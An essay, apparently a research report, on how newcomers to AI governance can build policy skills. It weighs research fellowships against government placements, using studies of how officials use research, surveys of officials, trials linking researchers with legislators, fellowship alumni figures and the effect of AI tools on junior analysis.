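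The other side can point to Ball's first meeting, which a colleague had to save even though Ball had read other people's essays about such work over the years. His training had covered little beyond ethics rules and computer systems. The podcast's introduction mentions that he also used language models to simulate feedback from agencies, so some rehearsal is possible without officials, but it's not clear how much it helped.

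One of Ball's reasons for leaving also supports the case for government experience. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he says that carrying out the plan called for "an entirely separate skillset" and that he expected to do only a B-plus job of it. He describes his knowledge of the federal government as intermediate, since most of his earlier research was on state and local policy. Someone who had spent a few years in an agency might have run a better first meeting and been better prepared to stay and carry out the plan. But Ball also left because he wanted more freedom to try out ideas in public and because he and his wife were expecting their first child.

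Ball's quick progress may mean that running an interagency meeting is easier to learn than insiders suggest, or it may reflect the backing he had. President Trump had ordered the plan, and Ball says this clear mandate was a large part of his office's power. An official trying to get the same agencies to agree to something the president hadn't asked for would have had a much harder time, and might have needed far more than four meetings to learn how.

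This is also one person's account of his own work, and the agency officials may remember those meetings differently. Ball limits his advice to the White House, which he thinks may not be typical of government. He arrived with a decade of policy experience and was senior enough to chair the meetings. A 23-year-old in the same office would more likely have taken notes. She would have had no plan of her own to propose, but she could have watched the first meeting go badly and the fourth go well.

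## How researchers lose touch with practice and practitioners stop analysing

Dean Ball's four months in the White House were probably too short to change how he thinks, though within weeks he had less time to think. The risk is greater for people who spend years in one setting. A researcher can go on writing careful papers that no official needs, and a staffer can get very good at defending positions she no longer examines. Both may find the problem hard to notice because their colleagues do the same and are promoted for it.

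### How a researcher loses touch

Researchers often start to lose touch with practice when they choose a question. In the Federation of American Scientists' *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement*, a former leader of the White House budget office's evidence team complains that top journals reward novelty, elegant methods and positive findings. A researcher who never speaks to the agency she studies may do better at her university than a colleague who helps the agency design its policy. Think tanks depend less on journals, but newcomers there still have to stand out. Brundage tells them to find a niche, ideally a topic they were the first or the best to tackle. That is sensible advice for getting hired, but it also draws people towards unanswered questions, including some that have been neglected because nobody needs the answers.

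Researchers get comments from colleagues long before they see any sign of official use, so they learn mainly what other researchers like. The desire for prestige has the same effect. In his Horizon Institute for Public Service interview, Todd Moss says that if the people a newcomer admires treat an onstage chat with a retired secretary of state as the height of influence, the newcomer will aim for that too.

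Research can also arrive too late to be useful. The former evidence official recalls that federal evaluations routinely finished after the budget decisions they were supposed to inform. A large randomised trial takes longer than a fiscal year, and the people who had to act wanted two pages or a conversation. AI policy can move even faster. Someone who began a six-month study of the Biden administration's chip diffusion framework when it came out in January 2025 would have finished after the government had dropped it. Starting earlier doesn't necessarily help, because early papers tend to be too abstract.

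In 1979, Carol Weiss, a Harvard sociologist who studied how governments use research, listed what must happen for a study to change a decision directly. Somebody must face a well-defined choice and have the authority to make it. The choice must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, arrive while that person is still deciding, and not offend strong political interests. She called this an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances," according to AcaWiki's summary of her article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*.

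Most papers get no visible response, so the researcher can't tell whether her paper is useless or might be useful later, when policymakers take up its subject. It's easy to assume it will be useful later and start on another paper like it. After a few years of this, she may be an expert on a debate among a few dozen researchers.

### Caplan's two communities and Weiss's reply

In 1979, Nathan Caplan, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, offered what became the standard explanation. In his "two communities" account, researchers and policymakers have different values, rewards and languages. A researcher wants to be right and original and can take two years over it, while an official wants something workable within days. Both behave sensibly by the standards of their own community, so telling researchers to write more clearly won't fix much. If Caplan was right, a newcomer needs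 to learn how the other community works, and the most direct way is to take a job in it.

Weiss thought research had more influence than people could see by looking for direct effects. Her *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) describes interviews with 155 senior people in federal, state and local mental health agencies. Only 7 percent could describe a specific use of social science in their work, and 11 percent said they never used it. But half described general uses, such as keeping up with the field or finding out where people needed services. Another 22 percent said they didn't use research consciously but had absorbed it into how they thought.

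Weiss called this slow absorption "knowledge creep." She paired it with "decision accretion," because many of the officials denied that they made decisions. They advised, drafted, met and revised, and a policy gradually formed. In AI policy, for example, an agency might never formally decide what counts as a "frontier model." One office could borrow a definition from a paper for a memo, a second could copy it into draft guidance, and within a year everyone would be using it. The paper would have shaped the policy, but an interviewer who asked which study had influenced which decision would miss its effect.

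The two accounts are partly compatible. Weiss quotes a 1975 report by Caplan and colleagues, who had also found that officials absorb research into their overall view of a problem and can't easily separate it out. Conaway, who has spent a career trying to connect research and policy in education, thinks research is probably used this way far more often than it is used directly.

This is only limited reassurance for a newcomer, because Weiss's officials were specialists in mental health, and many had professional reasons to keep up with research. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, notes from a guest lecture by Weiss, this gradual kind of influence was much less common in the legislature than in the bureaucracy. The notes put reading time in Congress at about ten and a half minutes a day. Politicians mostly used research to support positions they already held.

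Research can also influence policy too slowly. Weiss studied DARE, a popular programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Evaluations found that the children were no less likely than others to use drugs as teenagers. Many of the school districts she looked at eventually cut back or dropped the programme, but only about eight years after the first such findings, when teenage drug use no longer seemed like a crisis. Someone who expects the main decisions about AI within five years can't wait that long for research to have an effect.

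Bad ideas can spread as easily as good ones. Weiss warned that sensational or mistaken findings travel by the same route, and that the belief that truth will win without any special effort has "a comforting quality." A researcher whose work is having no effect can always say that it is changing how people think, and nobody can prove otherwise.

However, Weiss's research gives a reason not to write only what officials ask for. For an earlier study, she condensed 50 mental health studies into two-page abstracts and asked people in the field which ones they would rely on. Research that challenged current policy did better, though she had expected people to prefer findings that matched their beliefs. They wanted it for rethinking the issue rather than for acting at once. So a good research apprenticeship should leave some room for unwelcome questions, provided the researcher knows whose assumptions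 she is challenging.

### What officials say they use

For the *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) tried to reach 915 people who had held senior national security posts under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush, and 234 completed the survey. Of those who said how they used social science arguments, 69 percent chose "intellectual background" and 13 percent said they applied them directly. Weiss found much the same pattern in a very different set of agencies more than thirty years earlier.

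Two-thirds of the officials rated area studies (detailed knowledge of a country or region) very useful, and 60 percent said the same of case studies of recent events. Only 18 percent rated quantitative analysis very useful, and only 4 percent formal models, which use mathematics to work out how states would behave. When Avey and Desch asked for an example of research that was no use to policymakers, one official named any paper longer than 10 to 15 pages.

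Better-educated officials were further from the scholars than less-educated ones, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from officials failing to understand the methods. LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014) quotes Avey and Desch's suggestion that people who know advanced techniques also know their limits. This counts against at least the simple version of the two-communities account, in which the communities only need a shared language.

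The sample was narrow, though. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* points out that the respondents were fairly senior and overwhelmingly from the Defense Department. Junior officials across the government often take up research too, and a newcomer's first reader in an agency is more likely to be a junior analyst than an assistant secretary.

A later survey by TRIP (2018), a research project on international relations at William & Mary, got responses from 625 current and former officials, this time including people who worked on trade and development. Thirty-six percent called quantitative analysis very useful, twice the share in the earlier survey. Trade officials deal with economists regularly, so the increase may reflect who answered rather than a change in opinion. Sixty-four percent called policy analysis, which compares options for a decision, very useful.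 Formal models were still near the bottom at 10 percent.

Of the same officials, 56 percent called lack of time a very significant obstacle to their colleagues' use of academic work, 45 percent said this of abstraction, and 35 percent of poor timing. Only 11 percent thought it a very significant problem that the work was too quantitative. A newcomer who is good at statistics therefore has no reason to drop them, but she does need to learn to explain on one page what the numbers mean for an upcoming decision.

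About 42 percent of officials rated think tank reports a very important source of information in their jobs, compared with 19 percent for scholarly journal articles and 63 percent for newspapers and magazines. Still, just over half said they related social science to their work at least a few times a week, and Avey, Desch and colleagues (2022), in *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?*, conclude from the same survey that officials frequently engage with academic ideas.

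TRIP also ran a small experiment in which it told officials that 52, 74 or 93 percent of experts in international relations had concluded that an unnamed policy would benefit the United States, with the figure chosen at random. The share of officials who said this would make them more likely to support the policy rose from 27 percent at the lowest figure to 56 percent at the middle one and 77 percent at the highest. Officials were predicting their own reaction to a policy with no details and no opponents, so the real effect is probably smaller. But the result suggests that a fair summary of what experts agree on is of some use to officials, and a junior researcher can write one. Experts in AI governance are often split, though, and an honest summary would have to include that disagreement.

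Many people have also worked in both communities, at least in American foreign policy. In the most recent survey, *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) found that 38 percent of their respondents had also held a position at a university and 29 percent at a think tank or private foundation. But only about 8 percent of the people contacted replied, and former academics may be more willing than others to answer a survey from academics.

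### What happened when somebody delivered the research

Officials may describe themselves too favourably in surveys, so experiments that record what they do are more convincing. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two such experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after seeing the findings. They reasonably valued larger studies more, but on average they didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

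In the second experiment, mayors were invited to an information session at the annual convention of Brazil's municipalities. The session covered research on a simple policy, sending taxpayers payment reminder letters, and ended with a printed brief. Columbia Business School reports that 15 to 24 months later, officials who had attended were 33 percent more likely to have introduced the letters. In absolute terms, Hjort and colleagues put the effect of informing mayors at 10 percentage points.

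That is a large effect for one session, and it is good news for researchers who have never worked in government, because the session didn't depend on inside knowledge of a particular town hall. But somebody had to pick a policy that a municipality could adopt fairly easily and find an event that hundreds of mayors would attend. A rule on testing frontier models needs agreement from several agencies and usually from a legislature, so a good presentation may not get it very far. The experiment is better evidence for training newcomers to choose an audience that can act and to write a short brief than for having them spend two years in an office.

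Max Crowley and colleagues tested a model in the US Congress that is closer to the AI governance case. The model, called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, starts with issues legislators already care about, such as the opioid crisis. Staff then match congressional offices with researchers who study the subject, arrange meetings and make sure someone follows up. Social Science Space's *Connecting Legislators and Researchers Leads to Policies Based on Scientific Evidence* (2024), by one of the model's developers, reports that legislators randomly assigned to this support introduced 23 percent more bills that referred to research evidence, and that their staff said they valued research more.

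Crowley and colleagues also randomised the researchers. In a statement reproduced in The Living Library's *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, they report gains in the researchers' knowledge, their motivation to work with policymakers and how much they did so. This is the closest thing to a test of a remedy for researchers losing touch with practice. It suggests that regular, organised contact with policymakers can teach researchers part of what a government job would, while they keep doing research.

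There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the trial. It dealt with child and family policy, where few companies have billions at stake, and people who had built the model took part in testing it. A bill that mentions research may never leave committee, and the research may not have influenced what the bill says. Weiss met an official who used research mainly because writing a plan required it.

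Who presents the research may also matter. According to Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*, also by a developer of the model, legislators generally consider university researchers more reliable and impartial than think tanks or lobbyists. Yet the officials in the TRIP survey relied more on think tank reports than on journals. The two findings concern different people, but they are also compatible, since a reader may trust a professor more and still use a think tank's report because it is shorter and arrived in time.

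The use of research also varies by party. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas and colleagues, 2025) traced the research cited in policy documents from congressional committees and think tanks over about 25 years. Committees under Democratic control were about 1.8 times as likely as Republican ones to cite scientific work, and left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely as right-leaning ones. The two sides also cited mostly different papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, because an office may cite a paper nobody there has read or use a finding without citing it.

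The habits a newcomer learns in a research fellowship may work better with one party than with the other. A memo with thirty academic references could reassure a Democratic committee aide and put off a Republican one. Weiss came across someone in Congress who openly chose research by its author and publisher and skipped anything that seemed too liberal. A researcher who wants to be useful to both parties needs to know which sources each one trusts, which is easiest to learn from people who have worked for them.

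None of these trials involved AI, and the evidence specific to AI is thin. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It quotes one respondent who thinks policymakers depend on "industry voices" and can't evaluate the technology independently. This is a single comment, but it fits the shortage of time that officials report, and if researchers don't offer them something usable, companies probably will.

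### How practitioners stop analysing

A government job can damage a person's judgment in less obvious ways, first by leaving little time to think. Moss says that people inside government are well placed to judge what is feasible but don't have "the time or space to think big." A legislative assistant covering nine issues can learn the main arguments on each but will rarely get to the evidence behind them. She knows this at first, but after a year or two of working from summaries, she may begin to feel that they contain everything she needs to know.

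Practitioners also start to read for a different purpose. Some of Weiss's officials looked for research to clarify their thinking before taking a position, but others wanted it to defend a budget or win over a legislature. About 15 percent of the officials mentioned this second use without prompting. One official wanted to see what others had found before taking a position, but when pushing one would "scurry around and find all the articles for it." In a busy office, the member or agency head often sets the position, so staff are left to search for support. They can do this well every week without ever asking whether the position is right.

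Weiss's decision accretion makes this worse, because there may never be a moment when anyone has to ask. If a policy grows out of forty small edits, each editor can reasonably think that someone else made the real decision.

Practitioners publish so little that outside critics rarely get the chance to point out weak analysis. Colleagues check a government memo closely, but mainly to see whether the office can defend it and whether another agency will object, so a weak argument that offends nobody can get through.

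Loyalty can also gradually stop practitioners from questioning their goals. 80,000 Hours writes that the longer campaign staff work within a political coalition, the easier it becomes to adopt its priorities as their own, and that making friends and winning promotions makes it harder to ask whether they should be doing something else. People who joined to reduce a particular risk may end up working for the party's success instead, which is a form of value drift. A congressional office seems likely to have a similar effect, because staff jobs depend on the member's reelection.

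Value drift is hard to distinguish from learning. Suppose a newcomer starts work in the Senate convinced that Congress should license frontier models, and two years later thinks licensing is a bad idea. She may have learned that no agency could run the scheme, or she may have noticed that people who talk about licensing don't get invited to meetings. The two can feel the same to her. Researchers face this problem too, because a think tank has funders and a house view, and a young researcher who disagrees with both has reason to worry about her career.

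Turnover is the best-documented part of this problem. The short average stay in House offices limits how far most staff can drift from analysis, but it also means that the remaining staff can lose track of why their office took a position. There is much less evidence on workload. The 2024 survey of senior congressional staff was small, and 80,000 Hours lists a high risk of burnout in campaign work without giving figures. The TRIP survey adds a large sample of officials who say their colleagues are too busy to follow academic work, but this doesn't quite show that those colleagues have stopped analysing.

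The only evidence for value drift and the loss of analytical habits is testimony from people who have done the work. Nobody seems to have tested a group of newcomers before and after time in government to see whether their aims changed or how well they weighed evidence. The mechanisms people describe are plausible, but a newcomer can't look up how likely either change is.

### What a mentor can check

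The warning signs below are easy to check, but nobody has tested whether any of them predicts trouble, so they are best used as reasons to ask more questions.

A mentor can start by asking a researcher who would use the paper. "Policymakers" is a bad answer, "the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee" is a better one, and the name of an aide and the bill that aide is working on is best. If the researcher can't be more specific than "policymakers", the remedy is to meet some of these people before writing any more. The Crowley trial supports that remedy, but it tested organised matching with follow-up, so a newcomer who sends cold emails to twenty offices may get different results.

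The test can be unfair to early work. In 2019, a mentor who applied it strictly might have told CSET's researchers to drop their work on chips. For such projects, it makes more sense to ask what decision might come up in a few years and which office would make it. A researcher who can answer has thought about how the work could be used, even if nobody is waiting for the paper.

Moss has a good question for think tank staff who have published an op-ed: what were they trying to achieve? Some will say that a senator's aide called, and some will admit that nothing happened. A mentor should worry if a researcher treats publication as the achievement. The researcher could then turn the op-ed into a one-page brief and present it to a group of people who can act on it. The Brazilian experiment supports combining a talk with a brief for a simple policy, but it doesn't show that the brief would have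 worked on its own.

Researchers can also lose touch with practice by not knowing when decisions will be made. The former federal evidence official advises them to learn the decision calendar, including budget deadlines and programme renewal dates, and to treat any finding that arrives too late as if it didn't exist. This advice comes from long experience rather than a trial, but learning the calendar takes only an afternoon and might have saved somebody six months of work on a rule that was about to disappear.

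A mentor might also ask when an official last told the researcher that an idea wouldn't work. Such objections improved Moss's plan for a development finance agency. If no official has objected in a year, the researcher is probably showing work only to friends, or only once it is too polished to change. She could take a half-finished idea to one insider a month. This suggestion is based on Moss's own record, and a beginner won't get as many meetings as Moss, a former deputy assistant secretary.

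The most telling way to check whether a staffer is still analysing is to ask her for the best objection to her office's position. A good answer would satisfy someone who holds the opposing view, while a poor one describes the other side's motives ("they're just protecting the companies") and leaves out its reasons. She can practise by writing one page for the other side before each big memo and showing it to somebody who disagrees with her boss. This seems a reasonable exercise, but it hasn't been tested in a congressional office, and some bosses would dislike it.

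If everything a staffer has looked up in the past three months supports a conclusion the office had already reached, she has stopped using research to find things out. She could choose one issue on which her boss has no position yet and read about it before anyone asks. Contact with researchers may also help. Staff in the offices that Crowley and colleagues supported came to value research more, though the trial didn't measure whether they also reasoned better.

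A mentor can reveal shallow knowledge by asking where a number came from. A staffer who covers many issues can't trace every figure, but she should be able to do it for one subject. She could use a congressional recess to read two or three full papers on model testing. Nobody has tested this approach, and it won't work if her boss's trips home take up the recess.

Value drift is the hardest to check because the person affected usually has good reasons for each step. Before starting a job, a newcomer can write down what it is for and what would be a reason to leave. A year later, she can go through the page with a friend who works elsewhere and whose career doesn't depend on the same party. If she has changed her mind about licensing, the friend can ask what she learned that changed it. An agency's staffing figures or a failed pilot would be a good answer. If she can only say that nobody serious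 believes in licensing any more, she should probably talk to a few people who still support it.

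## Which training leads to jobs, and how AI changes junior research work

Newcomers can pick up an office's habits, good or bad, only if it hires them, and competition for places is severe. GovAI takes 60 to 70 people twice a year for its three-month fellowship and accepts about 0.5 percent of applicants, according to *Talent Program Manager*, a GovAI job advertisement from autumn 2026. That implies roughly 13,000 applications per cohort. Nearly all applicants will need another way into the field, so it matters which training employers reward.

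### What employers told MATS

In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they need. Most interviews were about technical AI safety, and MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. In governance, the main shortage was of people who know policy and have worked directly in government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or what a regulator can do. Employers also wanted people who can explain technical issues to non-experts, get on with opponents and accept partial wins.

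MATS recommends putting governance trainees into real policy processes that involve several parties. It rates this far above policy projects done in isolation.

That favours a policy apprenticeship, though less clearly than it first appears. The hosts MATS suggests include think tanks and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as well as congressional offices and agencies. A research assistant who prepares a memo for a committee's staff and goes to the meeting is taking part in a real policy process, in a way that an intern who spends the summer entering data in the Capitol is not. People can also close part of the gap without a job, for example by learning from a book which agencies exist. MATS thinks people can't learn political timing, how institutions behave or how to build relationships across party lines by reading.

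Even if a third of the interviews had been about governance, this finding would be based on seven or eight people. The interviewees also came from the network that MATS already knows, and MATS thanks Coefficient Giving, a major funder of that network, for its support. But MATS runs research fellowships, so it has no obvious reason to play down isolated research projects.

In 2024 Brundage had the impression that AI policy had too many junior people and too few senior ones, which the interviews also help explain. MATS found a similar shortage in technical organisations, where each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before mentoring quality drops. The organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision. That makes sense for each organisation, but it means few juniors get the training they need to become senior.

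GovAI's recent advertisements suggest that the shortage has lasted. In the autumn it wrote that many of the field's greatest needs are for experienced people, such as research supervisors, research managers, policy advisers and heads of operations or communications. Some months earlier, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* gave a similar list of jobs in high demand, including policy engagement. Neither list mentions junior researchers. GovAI was recruiting for non-research work both times, so it had a reason to stress that demand.

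Employers for whom a hiring mistake would be especially harmful want to have worked with a candidate already, or to hear about them from a colleague they trust. According to MATS, this matters more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Employers give little weight to a professor's praise, because professors routinely call their students brilliant, but they take a frank assessment from a known AI safety researcher seriously.

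This creates a problem for people who start in government. Someone who has spent two years with a House committee has the experience that governance employers say they lack, but her best reference comes from a staff director they may never have heard of. A research fellow has a reference they recognise but lacks that experience. The finding about references comes mostly from technical organisations, however, and a Washington think tank may well know the staff director. Still, a congressional staffer who hopes to move into an AI governance group later would benefit from writing something with one of its researchers first.

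### What the fellowships report about their alumni

Fellowships publish figures on where their alumni go, but they count different things. In the call for applications that Binghamton University reposted in July 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service counts people who moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. Its job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, is vaguer and gives only "a large majority." TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) counts those who became full-time congressional staff. TechCongress has also given a broader figure that includes the whole public sector and "social impact" work.

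The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) accepts scientists with doctorates and experienced engineers as policy fellows, according to its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Its figure for the share of fellows who stay in policy comes from *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*, an undated page for former fellows.

The broadest count for research fellowships is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which is based on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine programmes. The programmes include GovAI, MATS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS has also published what each member of its first class did next.

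| Programme | Size | Where alumni went | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon (placement) | More than 80 placed since 2022, and 35 more in 2026 | Over 90% in full-time policy or government jobs | Horizon Institute for Public Service, 2026; Binghamton University, July 2026 |
| TechCongress (placement) | 130 placed by the end of 2025 | 35 (27%) became full-time congressional staff; two-thirds in the public sector or "social impact" | TechCongress, December 2025; TechCongress, June 2025 |
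| AAAS (placement) | 148 in the 2025–26 class | About half stayed in policy | AAAS, 2026; AAAS, undated |
| GovAI (research) | 60–70 people, twice a year | Part of Clay's sample, in which about 80% worked in AI safety | GovAI, autumn 2026; Clay, undated |
| IAPS (research) | 12 in 2024 | Part of the same sample | IAPS; Clay, undated |
| MATS (research, mostly technical) | 218 profiles in Clay's sample | Part of the same sample | Clay, undated |

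These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the programmes because they count different outcomes. A fellow who leaves Congress for a think tank counts as a success in Horizon's figure but not among TechCongress's 35. AAAS fellows often have a scientific career to go back to, and about a quarter return to their old field. AAAS doesn't treat this as a failure, and it may be a good result when a chemist returns to her university knowing how an agency works.

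When Horizon had placed a little over 50 people, Founders Pledge reported in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who had finished the programme was still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and recommends Horizon to them, thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. The figure has fallen only slightly after two or three more years of results, which is impressive, but fellows who finished last summer have had little time to leave.

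Clay's 80 percent is a rougher estimate. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety and says he was "eyeballing it a bit." He could find only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have since left the field may have dropped it from their profiles. Two readers were surprised that the figure was so high, but Clay pointed out that MATS had found a similar share among its own alumni.

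The two kinds of fellowship also seem to lead to different employers. Most of the people in Clay's sample who stayed in AI safety worked for nonprofits, and about 11 percent of the whole sample went on to another fellowship. The overlap between GovAI and other governance programmes was especially strong. Thirteen people had done both GovAI and ERA, a similar research fellowship, and nine had done both GovAI and IAPS. One of Clay's readers thought doing more than one fellowship was fine, since some people need six months to change careers and others need three. But a newcomer can also spend a year in research fellowships and still be looking for a job.

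### What a programme adds

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and 90 of them are working in policy three years later. Another 100 applicants just missed a place, and 80 of them got into policy anyway. The programme may then have caused only ten of its 90 successes. The other 80 would be due to a selection effect, because the programme admitted people who were likely to go into policy without its help.

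The figure of ten is also uncertain. If the selectors chose well, the people they admitted were a little stronger than those they turned away, and perhaps 85 of them would have succeeded without the fellowship, which would reduce the ten to five. But some of the near misses may have entered the field through a different fellowship. In that case the comparison understates how useful fellowships are in general, though it is still fair to this one.

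Fellowships admit people who already have substantial experience. Christian Chung, a member of IAPS's first class, had worked for more than ten years as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government and was doing a doctorate at Princeton, so three months at IAPS can't explain much of his later career.

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) makes nearly the comparison that the invented example calls for. It follows 2,141 fellows and finalists from four American public sector fellowships, using public career profiles that cover up to 19 years per person. The finalists had reached the last stage of selection but never started the fellowship. The study compares how much the rate of government employment changed in each group, so any difference between the groups that stayed constant over time does not affect the result.

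Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government in the year after the fellowship. The gap narrowed over time but was still there eight years after the fellowship started. The programmes changed where people worked, but fellows were no more likely than finalists to have a job. Finalists more often went into universities, consulting, law and technology companies.

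This is good evidence that a placement fellowship can do more than select people who would have succeeded anyway. But many finalists who narrowly missed the fellowship got into government without it, with 57 percent working there at some point afterwards. The 57 percent figure covers many years and the 30-point figure covers only one, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

Some of the effect may come from fellows keeping a job they already had, because some fellowships let the host agency hire a fellow directly at the end. That still helps the fellow, but it is little evidence of what she learned. Some finalists may also have turned down government for something better, which would make the fellowship's effect look larger than it is. None of the four programmes is about AI, and one of them, the Presidential Management Fellows program, no longer exists. Fortune's *Young people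 say they feel crushed* (2025) reported that the program had recently accepted as few as 3 percent of applicants.

Research fellowships could be studied in the same way, and at least one outside AI already has been. In *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention*, researchers at a US cancer programme compared the later careers of 205 former fellows, some of whom had started in the 1980s, with those of everyone the programme had interviewed in the same years but not selected. GovAI, Horizon and TechCongress all interview applicants, so they could build a similar comparison group from their own records.

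Better still, a programme could admit its clear favourites as usual, then hold a lottery for the remaining places among applicants it can't choose between. Someone who doesn't know who won a place would check on everyone in the lottery after one, three and five years, and record whether each person works in government, at a think tank or elsewhere, and whether the job involves AI. If research and placement fellowships used the same definitions, newcomers could compare the two.

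The main difficulty is getting enough participants. The study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 90 and 80 percent. TechCongress, with 15 fellows a year, is too small to run it alone. GovAI might manage it in about three years if it filled half its places by lottery. It has so many applicants that it must already reject people it can hardly distinguish from those it admits. Detecting a difference as large as 90 versus 60 percent would take just over 30 people in each group.

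Until somebody runs such a study, a newcomer should read "over 90 percent of alumni stay in policy" mainly as a description of who gets in. The figure is still useful, because a programme that attracts people likely to stay in policy can offer good colleagues, and its name may reassure an employer. But being rejected doesn't mean an applicant can't get into policy another way.

### Whether AI makes junior analysis less valuable

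Much junior policy work consists of finding documents, summarising them and writing first drafts, all of which AI models now do quickly. A student considering two years as a research assistant has reason to ask how much of the job will remain.

The head of the French think tank CeSIA expects research to lose value compared with persuasion. In an addendum to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he argues that AI will become good at finding ideas and excellent at forecasting but can't automate consensus. He therefore expects the need for agreement to hold back progress even more than it does now. As evidence, he observes that policymakers pay little attention even to forecasters with good records.

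That observation supports only half of his argument, because it suggests that better analysis doesn't automatically produce agreement but doesn't show that AI can't help people reach agreement. Dean Ball used language models to rehearse how agencies might respond to his drafts, and a negotiator could use one to find wording that both sides might accept. But a model can't take responsibility for the deal. A senator who drops an objection wants to know that the other office will keep its word, and for now that assurance depends on people who have dealt with each other before.

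The people MATS interviewed expected judgment to become more valuable. Senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they recognise badly designed code and tell the model how to fix it. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good questions, work well with others and direct AI systems.

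This evidence is a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since then. It also comes from engineers, so it may not fully apply to policy work. Bad code often fails a test or breaks something, but a memo that recommends giving an agency a power it already has will look fine until someone who knows the agency reads it. Uncritical use of AI could therefore do more harm in policy work, and the ability to spot mistakes could be more valuable, though employers might take longer to notice who has it.

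The UN consultation that the head of CeSIA searched is a small example. An AI model found the submissions about loss of control that a search for one word had missed, which might have taken a junior analyst a week or two. But the disputed claim was about extinction, which few of those submissions discussed. A model could have picked out those few too if asked, so the useful contribution was noticing that loss of control and extinction were different questions.

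The two views differ on how far automation will go. If the employers are right, a newcomer should learn to judge analysis, and research training is a good way to do that. If AI also becomes better than most people at judging analysis, as the head of CeSIA's expectations about forecasting suggest it might, relationships and trust will matter more, and a job in a legislature or a campaign looks like the better start. Planning a career around either prediction alone would be rash, and someone who can both judge analysis and build relationships is safer. Even in a job that depends on trust, people who can't tell good analysis from bad will struggle to stay trusted for long.

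AI has probably already made writing less useful for getting hired. When Brundage called written output the currency of AI policy careers in 2024, a good paper showed how its author reasoned, but now it may show only that the author has access to a good model. Aleena Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that TechCongress lets applicants use generative AI and finds it can help with brainstorming and editing, particularly for the policy memo. She says selectors notice when applicants use it to answer personal questions or write large parts of their essays, and reminds applicants that everyone has access to the same models.

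Selectors can't count the cases they miss, so there may be more than they think. Employers who trust documents less are likely to rely more on having worked with a candidate and on references from colleagues they trust. MATS says its interviewees already hire this way. Some of them wanted longer trials, because three months often isn't enough to tell an independent researcher from one who needs close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could see four or five times as many people. Either way, a newcomer would have to show how she works as well as what she has written. She can prepare by keeping notes on why she rejected a source or changed a conclusion, since an interviewer may well ask.

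### AI in congressional offices

There isn't much public evidence yet on how AI has changed the work of junior staff in Congress. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, which lists the 2026 assignments of its 15 fellows, includes one clear case. Evan Straka, in Senator Mark Warner's office, is helping develop ways for staff to use AI to research, track and process information. A large part of a legislative correspondent's job is tracking bills and doing background research. But the listing describes a project that is just starting, and it doesn't show that the office needs fewer correspondents.

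Comparable accounts from think tanks are hard to find. A think tank might use AI to produce the same papers with fewer assistants, or keep the assistants and produce more papers, though officials already have no time to read the existing ones. It could also have the models do the drafting and send the assistants to talk to officials, which would be closest to what MATS recommends.

### How people learn judgment if the junior tasks disappear

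Senior people gained much of their judgment by doing the work that AI now does. A legislative correspondent who writes two hundred letters about her boss's votes learns what he will support. If a model writes the letters and she only sends them, she learns much less in the same job. Lave and Wenger's apprentice tailors would likewise have needed a different first task if a machine had made the buttons and cuffs.

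Checking the AI model's work is the obvious job for junior researchers. Offices need someone to do it, and a beginner can start with small tasks, such as checking whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. But MATS's engineers suggest that beginners are bad at this, and someone who has never written a hearing memo doesn't know what a good one leaves out.

So newcomers probably need to keep doing some tasks by hand for a while, even when a model is faster. A research assistant could write her own two-page brief, ask a model for another, and take both to her supervisor, who would explain which is better and why. Collins and colleagues recommended much the same exercise in the 1980s, with an expert's version in place of the model's. She could also ask the model for objections to her draft and decide which of them matter before her supervisor does. A model that explains its edits may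 even be a better tutor than a legislative director who never does, as long as someone tells her when the model is wrong.

Nobody has tested these exercises on policy staff, and they all take time from senior people, who are already in short supply. An employer also has little reason to pay for slow work by someone who will leave in two years. Fellowships can help, because when Horizon pays the salary, the host can more easily let a fellow write a memo the slow way. A newcomer comparing offers could ask each supervisor which tasks the office still gives to beginners and who reviews the results with them.

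### Hiring for the Congress that begins in January

The new Congress needs staff now, but the main fellowships have already closed their applications for next year. TechCongress's deadline was June 25 and Horizon's was August 30, both before the midterms. A graduate who only became interested in November has to apply to offices directly.

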